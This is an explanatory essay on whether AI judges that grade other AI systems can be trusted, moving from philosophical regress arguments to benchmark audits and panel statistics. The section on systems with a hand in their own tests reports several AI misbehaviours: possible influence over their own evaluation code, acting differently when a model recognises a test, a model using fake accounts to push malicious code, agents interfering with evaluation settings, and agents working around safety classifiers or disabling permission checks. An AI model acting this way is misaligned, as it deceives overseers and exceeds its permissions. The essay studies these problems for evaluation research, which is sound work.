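# The regress of trust when AI systems are used to evaluate AI systems

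## The regress argument and the ways a regress can stop

An AI judge is an AI model that scores, compares or labels another model's output. Most judges are large language models (LLMs), so researchers also call the practice LLM-as-a-judge. A developer gives the judge an item, some criteria and perhaps a reference answer. The judge returns a verdict, often with an explanation. The verdict may be a score for one answer, a choice between two, or a ranking of several. Developers use these verdicts to measure finished systems, label data and steer the training of new models, as Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues describe in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025).

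Suppose a company wants to know how many of the 10,000 answers its tax chatbot gave last month are correct. A tax adviser who spent three minutes on each would need 500 hours. An AI judge checks them all in an afternoon and marks 9,200 as correct, but the company still needs a reason to believe the judge.

Speed and cost explain most of the appeal of AI judges. Huyen's *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us* gives the example of grading a book summary, where a person may need hours to read the book first and a model needs seconds. An AI judge can also apply any criterion that a developer can put into words, and it can run on live traffic because it needs no list of correct answers. In some fields, AI judges also appeal because the model under test already outperforms the experts a company could hire. By 2023, the toolmaker LangChain was reporting that AI judges did 58 percent of the evaluations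 on its platform. Huyen also acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI "seems tautological" and that some teams keep it only as a fallback.

In the meeting, the obvious reply to the doubter is to have a stronger model re-grade a sample of the answers. Suppose it agrees with the judge on 94 percent of them. The doubter then asks why the stronger model should be trusted.

### The argument in steps

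Written out, the doubter's reasoning goes like this:

1. A verdict deserves no more trust than the evaluator that gave it.
2. An evaluator deserves trust only after someone or something has validated it.
3. Validating an evaluator is itself an evaluation, so steps 1 and 2 apply to it too.
4. An endless chain of validations validates nothing.
5. So the chain must end, and it must end in human judgment.

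An evaluation chain is a sequence of evaluators, each trusted because another has validated it. Its end point is whatever the chain depends on that no other AI evaluator validates.

*LaajMeter* (2025), a paper on testing AI judges, makes nearly the whole regress argument. It asks "who evaluates the evaluator?", rejects a second LLM as a tempting but flawed answer, and treats comparison with expert human annotation as the gold standard. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of models that assess other judges' verdicts, reaches a similar conclusion. It argues that stacked models share similar biases and mostly check one another for consistency rather than truth, so human judgment remains essential.

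*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) does not go as far as step 5. It describes the same danger, in which a hierarchy of models agree with one another while drifting from the facts, and their shared bias toward fluency over accuracy grows at each level. But its remedy is comparison with criteria that are human or "task-grounded", so the chain need not end in a person's verdict if the task itself provides a check.

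### Endless chain, circle, stopping point

The ancient Greek sceptics known as Pyrrhonians had a standard regress argument against any claim, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs as "Agrippa's trilemma". They would ask the speaker for a reason, then for a reason for that reason, and so on. Either the reasons never run out, or one of them repeats, or the speaker stops at something with no reason behind it. The Pyrrhonians thought that all three outcomes were failures and that the only proper response was to suspend judgment. Much of the modern theory of knowledge consists of attempts to show that one of these outcomes is acceptable.

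**The endless chain.** Nobody runs an infinite stack of models. In practice, a team adds a layer whenever someone raises a doubt and stops when the money runs out. Peter Klein, the best-known defender of endless chains of reasons, sets out his position in *Infinitism*. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinitism in Epistemology*, infinitists grant that every chain anyone recites comes to an end, but they deny that any reason is immune to further challenge. They also hold that a good reason can strengthen a belief before anyone has supported the reason itself.

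If that is right, step 4 is too strong, and a second judge could add something even though nobody has validated it. Perhaps it could, where it has information that the first one lacked. Aristotle's objection still applies, though, because an endless chain doesn't explain where the justification comes from in the first place. This is a practical problem for a stack of models, since each level yields only a figure for how far it agrees with the level below.

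**The circle.** The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid compared using reason to prove reason reliable to asking a man whether he is honest. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* gives a newer example from Jonathan Vogel. Roxanne believes whatever her car's gas gauge shows, without knowing whether the gauge is reliable. Each time it reads "full", she concludes from the reading that the tank is full and counts this as a match. After many matches, she concludes that the gauge is reliable. Even if it is, she has learned nothing about its reliability. The tax company would make the same mistake if it checked its judge against labels written by the same model, and it would come close to doing so if the labels came from a closely related model.

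The general name for this is epistemic circularity, which occurs when an argument for a source's reliability draws its premises from that source. The argument is logically sound in form because the conclusion is not among the premises, but nobody could defend those premises for long without appealing to the conclusion. Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, uses the example of eyesight. If someone reports a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, we check by going to look. A camera could do the looking, a second instrument could read the camera's photographs, and a third could read the second, but at some point a person has to look at a reading.

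Alston is more relaxed about this circle than Reid. Suppose that seeing a tree, with no sign that anything is amiss, is enough to justify the belief that a tree is there. Then a person can collect a record of successful sightings and legitimately argue from it that eyesight is reliable. Requiring proof of reliability *before* the first sighting counts would start a regress, because the proof would need the same kind of backing. Alston's opponents think this makes reliability far too easy to establish. A later paper, *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?*, argues that the view has more serious drawbacks than even Alston thought. Alston conceded that such an argument cannot rationally persuade anyone who really doubts the source, and later added that it cannot separate good sources from bad ones. For example, if crystal-ball gazing were reliable, its record, as read in the crystal ball, would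 also show that it was reliable.

Alston's tolerance of circularity gives little comfort to a company with an AI judge. It concerns what he calls basic sources, such as perception and memory, where any otherwise good argument for a source's reliability has to draw on the source itself. An AI judge is not a basic source. A tax adviser can read some of the answers, just as Roxanne can fill the tank and see what the gauge shows, so the company does not have to rely on a circular argument.

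One proposed diagnosis of what goes wrong in these circles is that they produce beliefs that are not *sensitive*. A belief is sensitive if the person would not hold it were it false. Roxanne's belief is not, because her method would have produced the same perfect record if the gauge had been stuck at "full". A useful test of any validation of an AI judge is therefore whether a bad judge would have got a worse result. Sensitivity does have well-known counterexamples as a general theory of knowledge, and the result of the test depends heavily on how the judge is bad. Even a circular check can catch a source that errs at random, because it will contradict itself, but a source that errs systematically stays consistent.

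Chehbouni and colleagues point out that research on AI judges has concentrated on reliability, meaning whether verdicts stay stable across repeated runs and small changes of wording. Research has focused much less on validity, which is whether the scores capture the quality they are supposed to capture, and which systematic error undermines.

Foundationalists, who accept that a chain of reasons stops somewhere, must explain why the stopping point is not arbitrary. This difficulty has long been known as the problem of the criterion. One seems to need a method to know which claims are true, but one also seems to need some claims already known to be true to know which method works. Roderick Chisholm, who revived the problem in the twentieth century, saw only three responses, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion* lays out. Particularists start from cases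 and use them to choose a method, methodists start from a method and use it to decide the cases, and sceptics do neither. Chisholm thought that each response begs the question against the other two, and preferred to start from cases because that at least allowed some progress.

Both starting places are common in AI evaluation. A particularist team has people label a set of answers independently of the judge (an anchor set), then keeps whichever judge reproduces the labels. A methodist team writes a careful scoring guide, gives it to a model and accepts the scores. Chisholm objected that methodism starts from a sweeping general principle without any support for it. His objection fits the second team fairly well, since the team has no way to notice when the guide leads to a bad verdict.

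### Two sciences with the same problem

Physicists searching for gravitational waves ran into a version of this regress. The idea comes from Harry Collins, a sociologist who began fieldwork among them in 1972. Franklin (1999), in *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress*, summarizes it: a correct outcome is one obtained with a good apparatus, and a good apparatus is one that gives the correct outcome. Joseph Weber had claimed detections, but other groups built detectors and found nothing. Their results refuted Weber only if their detectors worked, and the surest way to tell whether such a delicate instrument worked was to see whether it got the right result, which was what the physicists disagreed about. Collins (2018), in *Gravitational waves and scientific realism*, holds that discrediting Weber's claims took both negative results and a determined effort by certain scientists to get everyone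 to agree on which experiments had been competent.

A natural objection to the regress is that a detector can be calibrated by feeding it a signal of known strength and seeing whether it responds. The groups did this with electrostatic pulses, but Collins argues that it need not have settled anything, because Weber could have denied that an electrostatic pulse mimics a gravitational wave. Franklin replies, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, that the gravity-wave case is not at all typical of physics. The difference lies in the adequacy of the stand-in signal, which is much less contentious in ordinary calibration. The encyclopedia's main entry, *Experiment in Physics* (1998), gives the example of a new spectrometer, which can be trusted because it reproduces the known spectral lines of hydrogen.

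Franklin seems right that most calibrations raise fewer doubts than Weber's. Whether an AI judge is more like the spectrometer or the wave detector depends on the job. If the tax company tests its judge on short questions with textbook answers and then uses it on long letters about unusual estates, the short questions play the same role as Weber's electrostatic pulse, and someone may reasonably doubt that they resemble the letters.

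Metrology, the science of measurement, stops the regress at a reference that the laboratory has to name. A shop's scale is checked against test weights, which are checked against better weights, and so on up to a national standard. Metrological traceability justifies relying on this chain. The JCGM, the international committee that maintains the field's vocabulary, defines it as a link from a result to a stated reference through "a documented unbroken chain of calibrations, each contributing to the measurement uncertainty". The US standards institute NIST uses the same definition and leaves other organisations responsible for establishing the traceability of their own results.

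The clause about uncertainty also applies to AI judges. Suppose an AI judge matches human verdicts on 90 percent of items, and a second judge matches the first on 90 percent. The disagreements may fall on different items, so the second judge is only guaranteed to match the humans on at least 80 percent. If verdicts are pass-or-fail and the disagreements are independent, the expected figure is 82 percent. For a third judge that matches the second on 90 percent, the guaranteed minimum falls to 70 percent. Reporting only that the last judge agrees with the one before it on 90 percent of items hides this loss.

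The comparison has two caveats. The JCGM notes that traceability does not ensure that a result is free of mistakes or accurate enough for its purpose. There is also no agreed definition that determines what counts as a good answer, as there is for a kilogram.

### Where the argument holds and where it gives way

Step 5 goes further than the earlier steps support. They show at most that the chain has to end in something other than another AI evaluator. Concluding that it has to end in human judgment requires the further premise that nothing else can end it, and there are counterexamples to that premise. Huyen gives the example of a function that should return the greatest common divisor of two numbers. If it returns anything but 5 for 15 and 20, it is wrong, whatever a judge thinks of the code. Similarly, a bot that plays Tetris gets a score, a forecast can be compared with what happened,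 and a small program can check a formal proof line by line.

A defender of step 5 can reply, with Alston's cameras in mind, that people are still involved, because somebody wrote the test and decided that it was the right one. That is true, but much weaker than the original claim. The person who wrote the test made one judgment, and the test may then grade 10,000 outputs that nobody reads. The original claim is as strong as before for work that nobody knows how to test. Huyen's example is a good essay, since no one has a measurable definition of "good".

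Step 2 claims that an evaluator deserves trust only after validation. This is true if someone wants to certify to others that a judge is accurate, but false if they only want good results from using it. If the tax company's judge happens to be accurate, throwing out the answers it fails will improve the service from the first day, whether or not anyone has checked the judge. Similarly, Roxanne does not run out of fuel, because her gauge works. But a lucky choice of judge does not entitle the company to tell anyone else that the judge is accurate. Alston draws a similar line between being justified in a belief and carrying out the activity of justifying it. An unvalidated judge is a sensible tool for sorting rough drafts, where mistakes do little harm and someone will soon notice them, but a poor basis for telling a regulator that 92 percent of the answers are correct.

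If every evaluator needs prior validation, then human evaluators do too, including the tax adviser and whoever validates the adviser. Applied evenly, steps 1 to 4 rule out trust in any evaluator, which is the result the Pyrrhonians wanted. Anyone who stops at human judgment has therefore already accepted an end point without complete proof.

That is defensible, since moderate foundationalists hold that a belief can be a proper starting point and still turn out false, as when someone sees what looks exactly like a tomato and is wrong. But it does mean that human verdicts are fallible. In a 2023 experiment that Huyen cites, human graders agreed with one another 81 percent of the time, slightly less often than they agreed with the model GPT-4. Chehbouni and colleagues argue that much of the validation of AI judges rests on human scores that may not themselves be valid. They trace the use of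 one popular set of human-scored summaries, whose original annotators compared five summaries at once on a scale of 1 to 5. Later papers tested AI judges against those scores but used other scales, and some used their own definition of fluency or gave none.

Human judges, then, have two advantages other than accuracy. They are less likely to share a model's particular mistakes, and on some questions, such as whether an explanation is helpful to the people who asked for it, their verdict is a large part of what the question is about. Neither advantage helps much in deciding whether a tax deduction is lawful, where a statute or a court ruling may be the better end point.

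The dispute is sharpest over plans to have AI systems evaluate whether other AI systems are aligned, meaning that they pursue what their developers intend. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has raised the concern that this is circular, since trusting a model to do the evaluation may require already knowing what an aligned model looks like, which is what the evaluation was meant to find out. The usual answer is gradual bootstrapping. Jan Leike proposed in 2022, while at OpenAI, that researchers need only build a system aligned well enough to speed up work on aligning its more capable successors, with people correcting it as they went.

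Vogel's term for what Roxanne does is also "bootstrapping", meant as a criticism. The history of the thermometer suggests how legitimate bootstrapping differs. It is the main example used by the philosopher Hasok Chang, whose work is the subject of NYU's lecture notes *Inventing Temperature*. Nobody could validate the first thermometers against a known temperature scale, because there was none. People began with their own sense of hot and cold and built crude instruments that broadly agreed with it. They then came to trust the instruments enough to correct that sense, and used them to build better instruments. Chang calls this epistemic iteration. It worked without an infallible starting point because each round added something the previous round had not supplied, such as the behaviour of freezing and boiling water. Roxanne's procedure adds no information beyond the gauge's readings. The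 question for a proposal to bootstrap alignment is what each round adds that did not come from the models.

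## Tracing an evaluation back to what it rests on

Asking what came from outside the models is useful for any published score. The first step is to list everything the score depends on. For a typical benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks on which developers compare models, the list has six links:

1. The tasks, and whoever wrote or chose them.
2. The answer key, or whatever else defines a right answer.
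3. The test harness, which is the software that hands the tasks to the model, runs any code it writes and collects its answers.
4. The judge that compares the answers with the key.
5. The validation of that judge.
6. The summary, meaning the averages, abstract and headlines through which most people learn of the result.

An auditor then asks of each link who checked it, against what, on what kind of items and when, and whether the checker was independent of the system under test. The date matters because a check can become outdated. An answer key for tax questions can be wrong after the next budget, and a provider may replace the model behind a judge without changing its name.

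The auditor notes next to each link whether it rests on a person, a calculation, another AI or nothing. A link marked "AI" or "nothing" may be sound, but a mistake there could go unnoticed, so the auditor asks the developer about those links first.

When tracing an evaluation back, it is easy to forget to check how its result was summarized. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a survey of research on getting web pages cited by AI search engines, follows one figure from the original experiment to its use in sales pitches. The founding paper in that field reported gains of "up to 40%". When researchers gave a model five documents and rewrote one, that document's share of the answer, weighted by position, rose from 19.3 to 27.2 percent. Vendors have since turned this into a general promise of ranking highly in ChatGPT, although the experiment never tested whether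 a search engine would find the page at all.

### One benchmark, link by link

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *LongDS-Bench*, tested AI agents on long data analyses. Their benchmark has 68 tasks containing 2,225 questions, and later questions often depend on definitions or filters from many questions earlier. The best of five models, Gemini-3.1-Pro, averaged 48.45 percent. Traced back, that number rests on the following:

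| Link | What stands behind it | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | People wrote three by hand; Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, drafted the rest from public notebooks; trained reviewers inspected them all | Person |
| Answer key | Reviewers reran the reference code; Codex solved the tasks again, and people looked into the mismatches | Person and AI |
| Test harness | An existing framework; repeat runs of two models gave similar scores | Nothing beyond stability |
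| Judge | People gave their own verdicts on 450 answers | Person |
| Judge's validation | One person per answer, with no second opinion | Nothing |
| Summary | Confidence intervals in the appendix | Calculation |

The judge was the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which marked each answer as right or wrong by comparing it with the key. To validate it, three annotators took 150 answers each. They saw the question, the key and the answer, but not the judge's verdict or its reasons, and they followed the same instructions as the judge. The results were:

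| | Person: right | Person: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passed | 207 | 22 |
| Judge failed | 9 | 212 |

The judge and the annotators agreed on 419 of the 450 answers, or 93.1 percent. Accounting for sampling error alone, the true agreement rate is probably between about 90 and 95 percent. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.86. This is decent evidence that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, given a key, decides whether an answer matches it much as a person would. But the task is close to clerical. The judge is instructed to require exactly the right numbers unless the key allows a tolerance, so the result is little evidence of how the same model would grade an essay.

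Hiding the judge's verdicts from the annotators was a good decision, as another part of the same paper suggests. Xu and colleagues also had Codex sort 3,207 wrong answers by type of error, then ran two human checks on 200 cases each. Annotators chose the same label as Codex 81.5 percent of the time when they could not see its label, and accepted its label 89 percent of the time when they could, even though the second sample deliberately included hard borderline cases. Because the samples differed, the gap does not cleanly measure how much a visible label sways people, but it is consistent with annotators being more likely to agree with a label they can see.

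The audit cannot show that the key is right. If an entry in the key is wrong, the judge and the annotator will both reject the correct answer, and the audit will count this as an agreement. Reviewers reran the reference code, but this shows only that the code gives the same answer every time, which it would do even with a wrong formula. They also inspected the tasks for reliable answers. Codex then solved the tasks again, and people examined the cases where its answer differed from the key. If Codex made the same mistake when drafting the key and when checking it, there would have been no mismatch, and the mistake would have survived unless a reviewer had already caught it. When Xu and colleagues later tested Codex on 12 of the tasks, it scored 65.55 percent, ahead of all five models. Codex may be the better agent, or its part in writing the key may have helped it. A few dozen answers worked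 out by hand, by someone who had not seen the key, would help distinguish between these explanations.

Each answer also had only one annotator, so there is no way to know how often two people would have disagreed, and some of the 31 discrepancies may be human errors.

Xu and colleagues balanced the sample by the judge's own verdicts, aiming for 225 passes and 225 fails. (The published counts add up to 229 and 221, a small discrepancy that an auditor would ask about.) Balancing is sensible because it guarantees plenty of both verdicts and gives a direct estimate of how often each is wrong. Of the passes, 22 in 229 were wrong (9.6 percent), and of the fails, 9 in 221 (4.1 percent).

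The judge had passed half the answers in the sample, but it passed only about 41 percent of answers across the five models. The table therefore doesn't directly estimate sensitivity, the share of truly good answers that the judge passes, or specificity, the share of truly bad ones that it fails. The unweighted figures are 95.8 percent for sensitivity and 90.6 percent for specificity, which make the judge look lenient. Reweighting the sample to match the 41 percent pass rate changes them to 93.9 and 93.5 percent, which removes most of the apparent leniency. Overall agreement barely changes, to 93.7 percent.

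The correction is small here because 41 percent is close to half. If the judge had passed only one answer in ten, with the same error rates among passes and fails, it would have rejected 29 percent of the right answers. The reweighted figures are still approximate because the sample also drew equally from six subject areas, so sports accounts for a sixth of the audited answers but only three of the 68 tasks.

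The abstract gives 48.45 percent for the best model, while the appendix gives a 95 percent interval of 41.8 to 55.0. That interval accounts only for which tasks happened to be in the benchmark, not for errors by the judge or in the answer key.

### How much a validation is worth one link further on

Suppose another team wants to use a cheaper judge, A, and tests it against an established judge, B. On the same set of yes-or-no items, A agrees with B 95 percent of the time, and B agrees with human labels 90 percent of the time. How often does A agree with the humans?

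With only two possible verdicts, A differs from the humans whenever A differs from B or B differs from the humans, but not when both happen at once, because two reversals bring A back to the human verdict. Let *a* be the agreement rate between A and B, *b* the rate between B and the humans, and *x* the share of items on which both disagreements occur. Then A disagrees with the humans on

(1 − *a*) + (1 − *b*) − 2*x*

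of the items. The overlap *x* cannot exceed the smaller of the two disagreement rates. It can be as low as zero, provided that *a* and *b* add up to at least 1, as they will for any judges worth using. So A's agreement with the humans lies between

***a* + *b* − 1** and **1 − |*a* − *b*|**.

If A agrees with B on 95 percent of cases and B is right on 90 percent, A's accuracy can be anywhere from 85 to 95 percent. At 95 percent, A disagrees with B only where B is wrong, and so corrects half of B's mistakes. At 85 percent, A repeats all of B's mistakes and adds some of its own. A makes three times as many errors at the bottom of the range as at the top, even though the two reported figures are the same. If A's disagreements with B are independent of B's mistakes, A's accuracy is 86 percent, close to the bottom. It will be lower if A tends to share B's mistakes, perhaps because the two are closely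 related models.

Each further link subtracts its disagreement rate from the guaranteed minimum. The formula assumes that all the comparisons use the same items, or at least random samples from the same kind of items. If someone compared A with B on easy questions and B with people on hard ones, the formula guarantees nothing about how often A agrees with people.

On LongDS-Bench, a new judge that matched DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 95 percent of answers could agree with human annotators on 88 to 98 percent. If the answer key were also wrong for 5 percent of the questions, the judge's agreement with the truth could be as low as 83 percent. The team could avoid much of this uncertainty by running the new judge on the 450 answers that people have already labelled. This anchor set would let them compare the judge with human annotators directly instead of through DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

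### When the system under test has a hand in the test

DeepSeek-V4-Pro was also one of the five models Xu and colleagues tested, so it graded its own answers. It came last, which makes a large bias in its own favour unlikely. The audit included 90 answers from each model and could have given a rough idea of whether the judge graded its own answers more leniently, but the published results are broken down by annotator, not by model.

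Developers of the most advanced models have a more serious version of this problem. In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on how the model was tested, Anthropic said that staff under time pressure had used the model extensively to debug its own evaluation infrastructure, fix problems and analyse the results. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such access to influence its own measurements, and that teams in a hurry may accept code changes they do not fully understand.

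It concluded that the risk had not been significant in this case because models trained by its current methods were unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals of their own, and because it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. The second reason is partly circular, since some of the search for evidence presumably ran on infrastructure that the model had helped to debug, but outside testers also examined the model.

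The same card also addressed whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher, and its answer rests mainly on the judgment of people inside the company. The model's benchmark scores had roughly reached the level where Anthropic could no longer easily use them to rule out that possibility. Anthropic therefore turned to staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could replace such a researcher.

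Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 has a section for Claude's own review of the alignment assessment, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a similar one. Such a review is useful when it finds faults, because people can check them. Its approval is worth much less, because a misaligned model would also have good reason to approve.

The Mythos 5.1 card also shows a developer discounting a result because part of the evaluation was weak. A version of the model without the usual safeguards scored in a range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the targets of the manipulation were simulated rather than human. That is a fair reason, but it would apply equally to a reassuring score against the same simulated targets.

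The evaluation harness can fail too. In July 2026, OpenAI agents interfered with evaluation settings. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a failure that began with human error. In four cases, Claude models broke into real third-party systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet.

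Anthropic's first scan used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts. It found three of the four known incidents but missed a set of transcripts in which models also had internet access, which contained the fourth. The gap was discovered in August, when Anthropic was assembling transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator. Anthropic then filtered roughly 481 million transcripts for signs such as public IP addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the filter flagged. This search found the four incidents again and nothing else as serious, which is some evidence that it catches incidents like those four. To learn whether it also catches other kinds, people would have to read a sample of the transcripts that Claude had cleared.

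A model that recognises a test can also behave differently in it without touching any code. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes results from Anthropic's attempt to measure how often this happens. In 43 percent of audit transcripts, Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice, up from 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. These figures come from an AI judge that scored evidence about the model's internal states, so an auditor would mark this link "AI" as well. cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

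The missing estimate matters to a current dispute. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models have behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement. Having more judges grade the same test transcripts would not settle the dispute, because those transcripts show only how the models behave in tests.

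Records of real use provide better evidence. Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1 caught the model working around safety classifiers or launching helper agents with permission checks disabled in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored outputs. That figure includes only what the monitoring caught. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in AISI's pre-release testing that many of the properties that let a monitor catch an agent's misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*).

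## Why more AI judges do not replace an outside check

A team that doubts its AI judge will often add more judges, for example by having three models from three companies grade each answer and taking the majority verdict. The case for such a panel goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who showed in 1785 that the majority becomes nearly certain to be right as voters are added. His result requires that each voter be right more often than wrong and that the voters err independently, and AI judges often fail both conditions.

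### Judges that favour their own work

The best reason to bring in a second model is self-preference, a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs, or those of closely related models, too generously. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) measured this bias on criteria that a program can check, such as "no commas" or whether code passes a hidden test. They had 12 models judge outputs that had failed these criteria and compared how often each model wrongly passed its own outputs with how often it wrongly passed those of unrelated models.

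On coding tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 1.8 times as likely to pass its own failures, and GPT-5 was 20 times as likely. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97 percent of its verdicts correct, so its ratio is relative to a low error rate. On simple instructions the effect was slight, and it was clear in only two of the judges.

The bias also affected scores on HealthBench, a test of medical chatbots with more subjective criteria. After adjusting for each judge's general strictness, GPT-5 gave itself about 4 extra points out of 100, and the small model Gemma 3 4B gave itself nearly 11. No program could check these verdicts, so Pombal and colleagues compared them with the majority vote of five AI judges. This part of the evidence therefore still depends on AI judges, although they argue that it understates the bias because models from the favoured families also vote on the panel.

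Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, question how much of a judge's apparent preference for its own answers is favouritism. A judge that picks its own wrong answer may be unable to see that it is wrong. To separate the two explanations, they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and ran the comparison again. If the judge chose the substitute just as often, its choice did not depend on who wrote the answer.

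Across 37,448 comparisons based on four earlier studies, the judges' uncertainty accounted for 89.6 percent of the apparent self-preference, and about half of the earlier results lost statistical significance. But some favouritism remained. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama 3.3 70B favoured its own wrong answers 65 percent of the time, 23 percentage points more often than it favoured other models' wrong answers.

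The two explanations have different remedies. A judge from another company helps against favouritism, and Pombal and colleagues found that a vote of five model families reduced self-preference without removing it. But if the first judge passed a wrong answer because it couldn't answer the question itself, a second judge that can't answer it either is little help.

### Questions the judge cannot answer

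*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI judges can grade answers to questions they cannot answer themselves. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, spending about an hour on each. Experts then graded 1,200 answers that six models had given to these questions and to some mathematics and reasoning problems. Without a correct reference, AI judges agreed closely with the experts only on questions the judges could answer. When GPT-4o had to choose the correct one of two answers, using its own answer as the reference, its agreement with the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa, fell from 0.86 to 0.16 on questions it could not answer.

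An expert's reference answer repaired most of the damage. With one, the small model Qwen 2.5 7B could judge better than the much larger GPT-4o could without one. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, Krumdick and colleagues also compared several kinds of reference:

| Reference given to the judge | Agreement with experts (kappa) |
|---|---|
| Written by a person | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o, verified as correct | 0.61 |
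| None | 0.46 |
| Deliberately wrong | 0.21 |

Whether someone checked a reference answer seems to matter more than who wrote it, and a wrong reference is worse than none. MT-Bench, a widely used benchmark, came with reference answers written by GPT-4. Krumdick and colleagues reviewed 40 of them and found that 15 were wrong or had invalid reasoning.

These models are now old, and current ones could probably answer many more of the questions. But developers most need to evaluate work at the edge of what models can do, where a judge's own answers are least reliable.

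The web article *Which LLM-as-a-Judge Should I (Not) Adopt?* calls this failure silent because a judge that shares the blind spots of the system it grades will produce high, confident scores. It recommends that human experts list the facts a good answer must contain and that a model only check whether they are there. For the tax company, an adviser would write down the deduction and its conditions, and the judge would check the chatbot's answer for them.

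### Judges that pass too much

A judge can also be lenient towards every model it evaluates, passing bad outputs along with good ones, which is called agreeableness bias. In the terms used for LongDS-Bench, such a judge has high sensitivity and low specificity.

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) measured how well AI models judge feedback on 366 faulty Python programs written by high-school students. Fourteen models wrote feedback, and the same fourteen judged whether each piece was valid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models, which took about 200 hours for five of them. Most judges accepted more than 96 percent of the valid feedback but caught less than 25 percent of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, at 53.5 percent, but it also rejected more of the valid feedback than any other judge.

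Only about 7.5 percent of the feedback was invalid, so a judge that passed everything would have been right about 92 percent of the time. A high agreement rate can therefore hide a judge's failure to catch wrong answers. Suppose 8,000 of the tax company's 10,000 answers are correct, and its judge has a sensitivity of 96 percent and a specificity of 25 percent. The judge would pass 7,680 correct answers and 1,500 wrong ones. That total of 9,180 is almost exactly the 9,200 the company saw, even though its real accuracy would be only 80 percent.

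Majority voting is a poor remedy. By Condorcet's theorem, when independent voters are usually wrong, adding more of them makes the majority more likely to be wrong. If fourteen judges each independently catch a quarter of bad outputs, a majority of them will reject a given bad output only about 1 percent of the time. The real judges did not err independently, and their majority caught 19.2 percent of bad outputs.

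Jain and colleagues did better with a veto, which let any four of the fourteen judges reject an item. The veto caught 30.9 percent of the invalid feedback and passed 95.5 percent of the valid feedback. It also reduced the largest error in any model's estimated quality to 2.8 percent, from 4.8 percent under majority voting on the same cleaned data. But it still missed most of the invalid feedback, and the researchers needed human labels to choose the four-vote threshold. Using such labels to model each judge's bias cut the largest error further, to 1.2 percent.

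### What a panel's votes are worth

Condorcet's other condition was independence. Judges have correlated errors when they tend to make mistakes on the same items, and a short calculation shows how much this reduces the benefit of adding judges.

Suppose that the error in each judge's score has variance *v*, and that the errors of any two judges have correlation *r*. Adding up the scores of *m* judges gives *m* variances of *v* and *m*(*m* − 1) covariances of *rv*. Dividing by *m*² gives the error variance of their average:

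***v*(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*m*)**

More judges shrink the second term towards zero but leave the first untouched. Independent judges would have an error variance of *v*/*m*, so the panel is worth

***m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)**

independent judges, a figure known as its number of effective votes. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.4, this is 9/4.2, or about 2.1. A hundred judges would be worth 2.46, and no number of them could exceed 1/*r*, which is 2.5.

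The formula assumes that judges are equally noisy and equally correlated, and it covers only the scatter of their errors. If every judge scores 5 points too high, the average is 5 points too high, however many judges are on the panel.

These numbers are realistic. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each item had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct. On the main dataset of 1,000 items, the judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the panel worth 2.18 votes. Its majority was right on 72.0 percent of items, and the best single judge on 71.8 percent. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points. (Identifying the best judge takes human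 labels, of course.)

Choosing models from different companies did not solve the problem. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation, and weighting their votes more cleverly recovered little of the lost accuracy. Some of the "errors" may be reasonable minority readings, since Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagreed. But even where at least 80 percent of people gave the same label, the nine judges provided only as much information as 2.67 independent votes.

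Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, repeated the exercise with a larger and newer panel of 32 models from ten providers, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. They ran the models on 1,000 items from each of three language-inference datasets, again with 100 human labels per item. Two of the datasets, MNLI and SNLI, use the task just described. In the third, αNLI, the task is to choose which of two explanations better fits a pair of observations.

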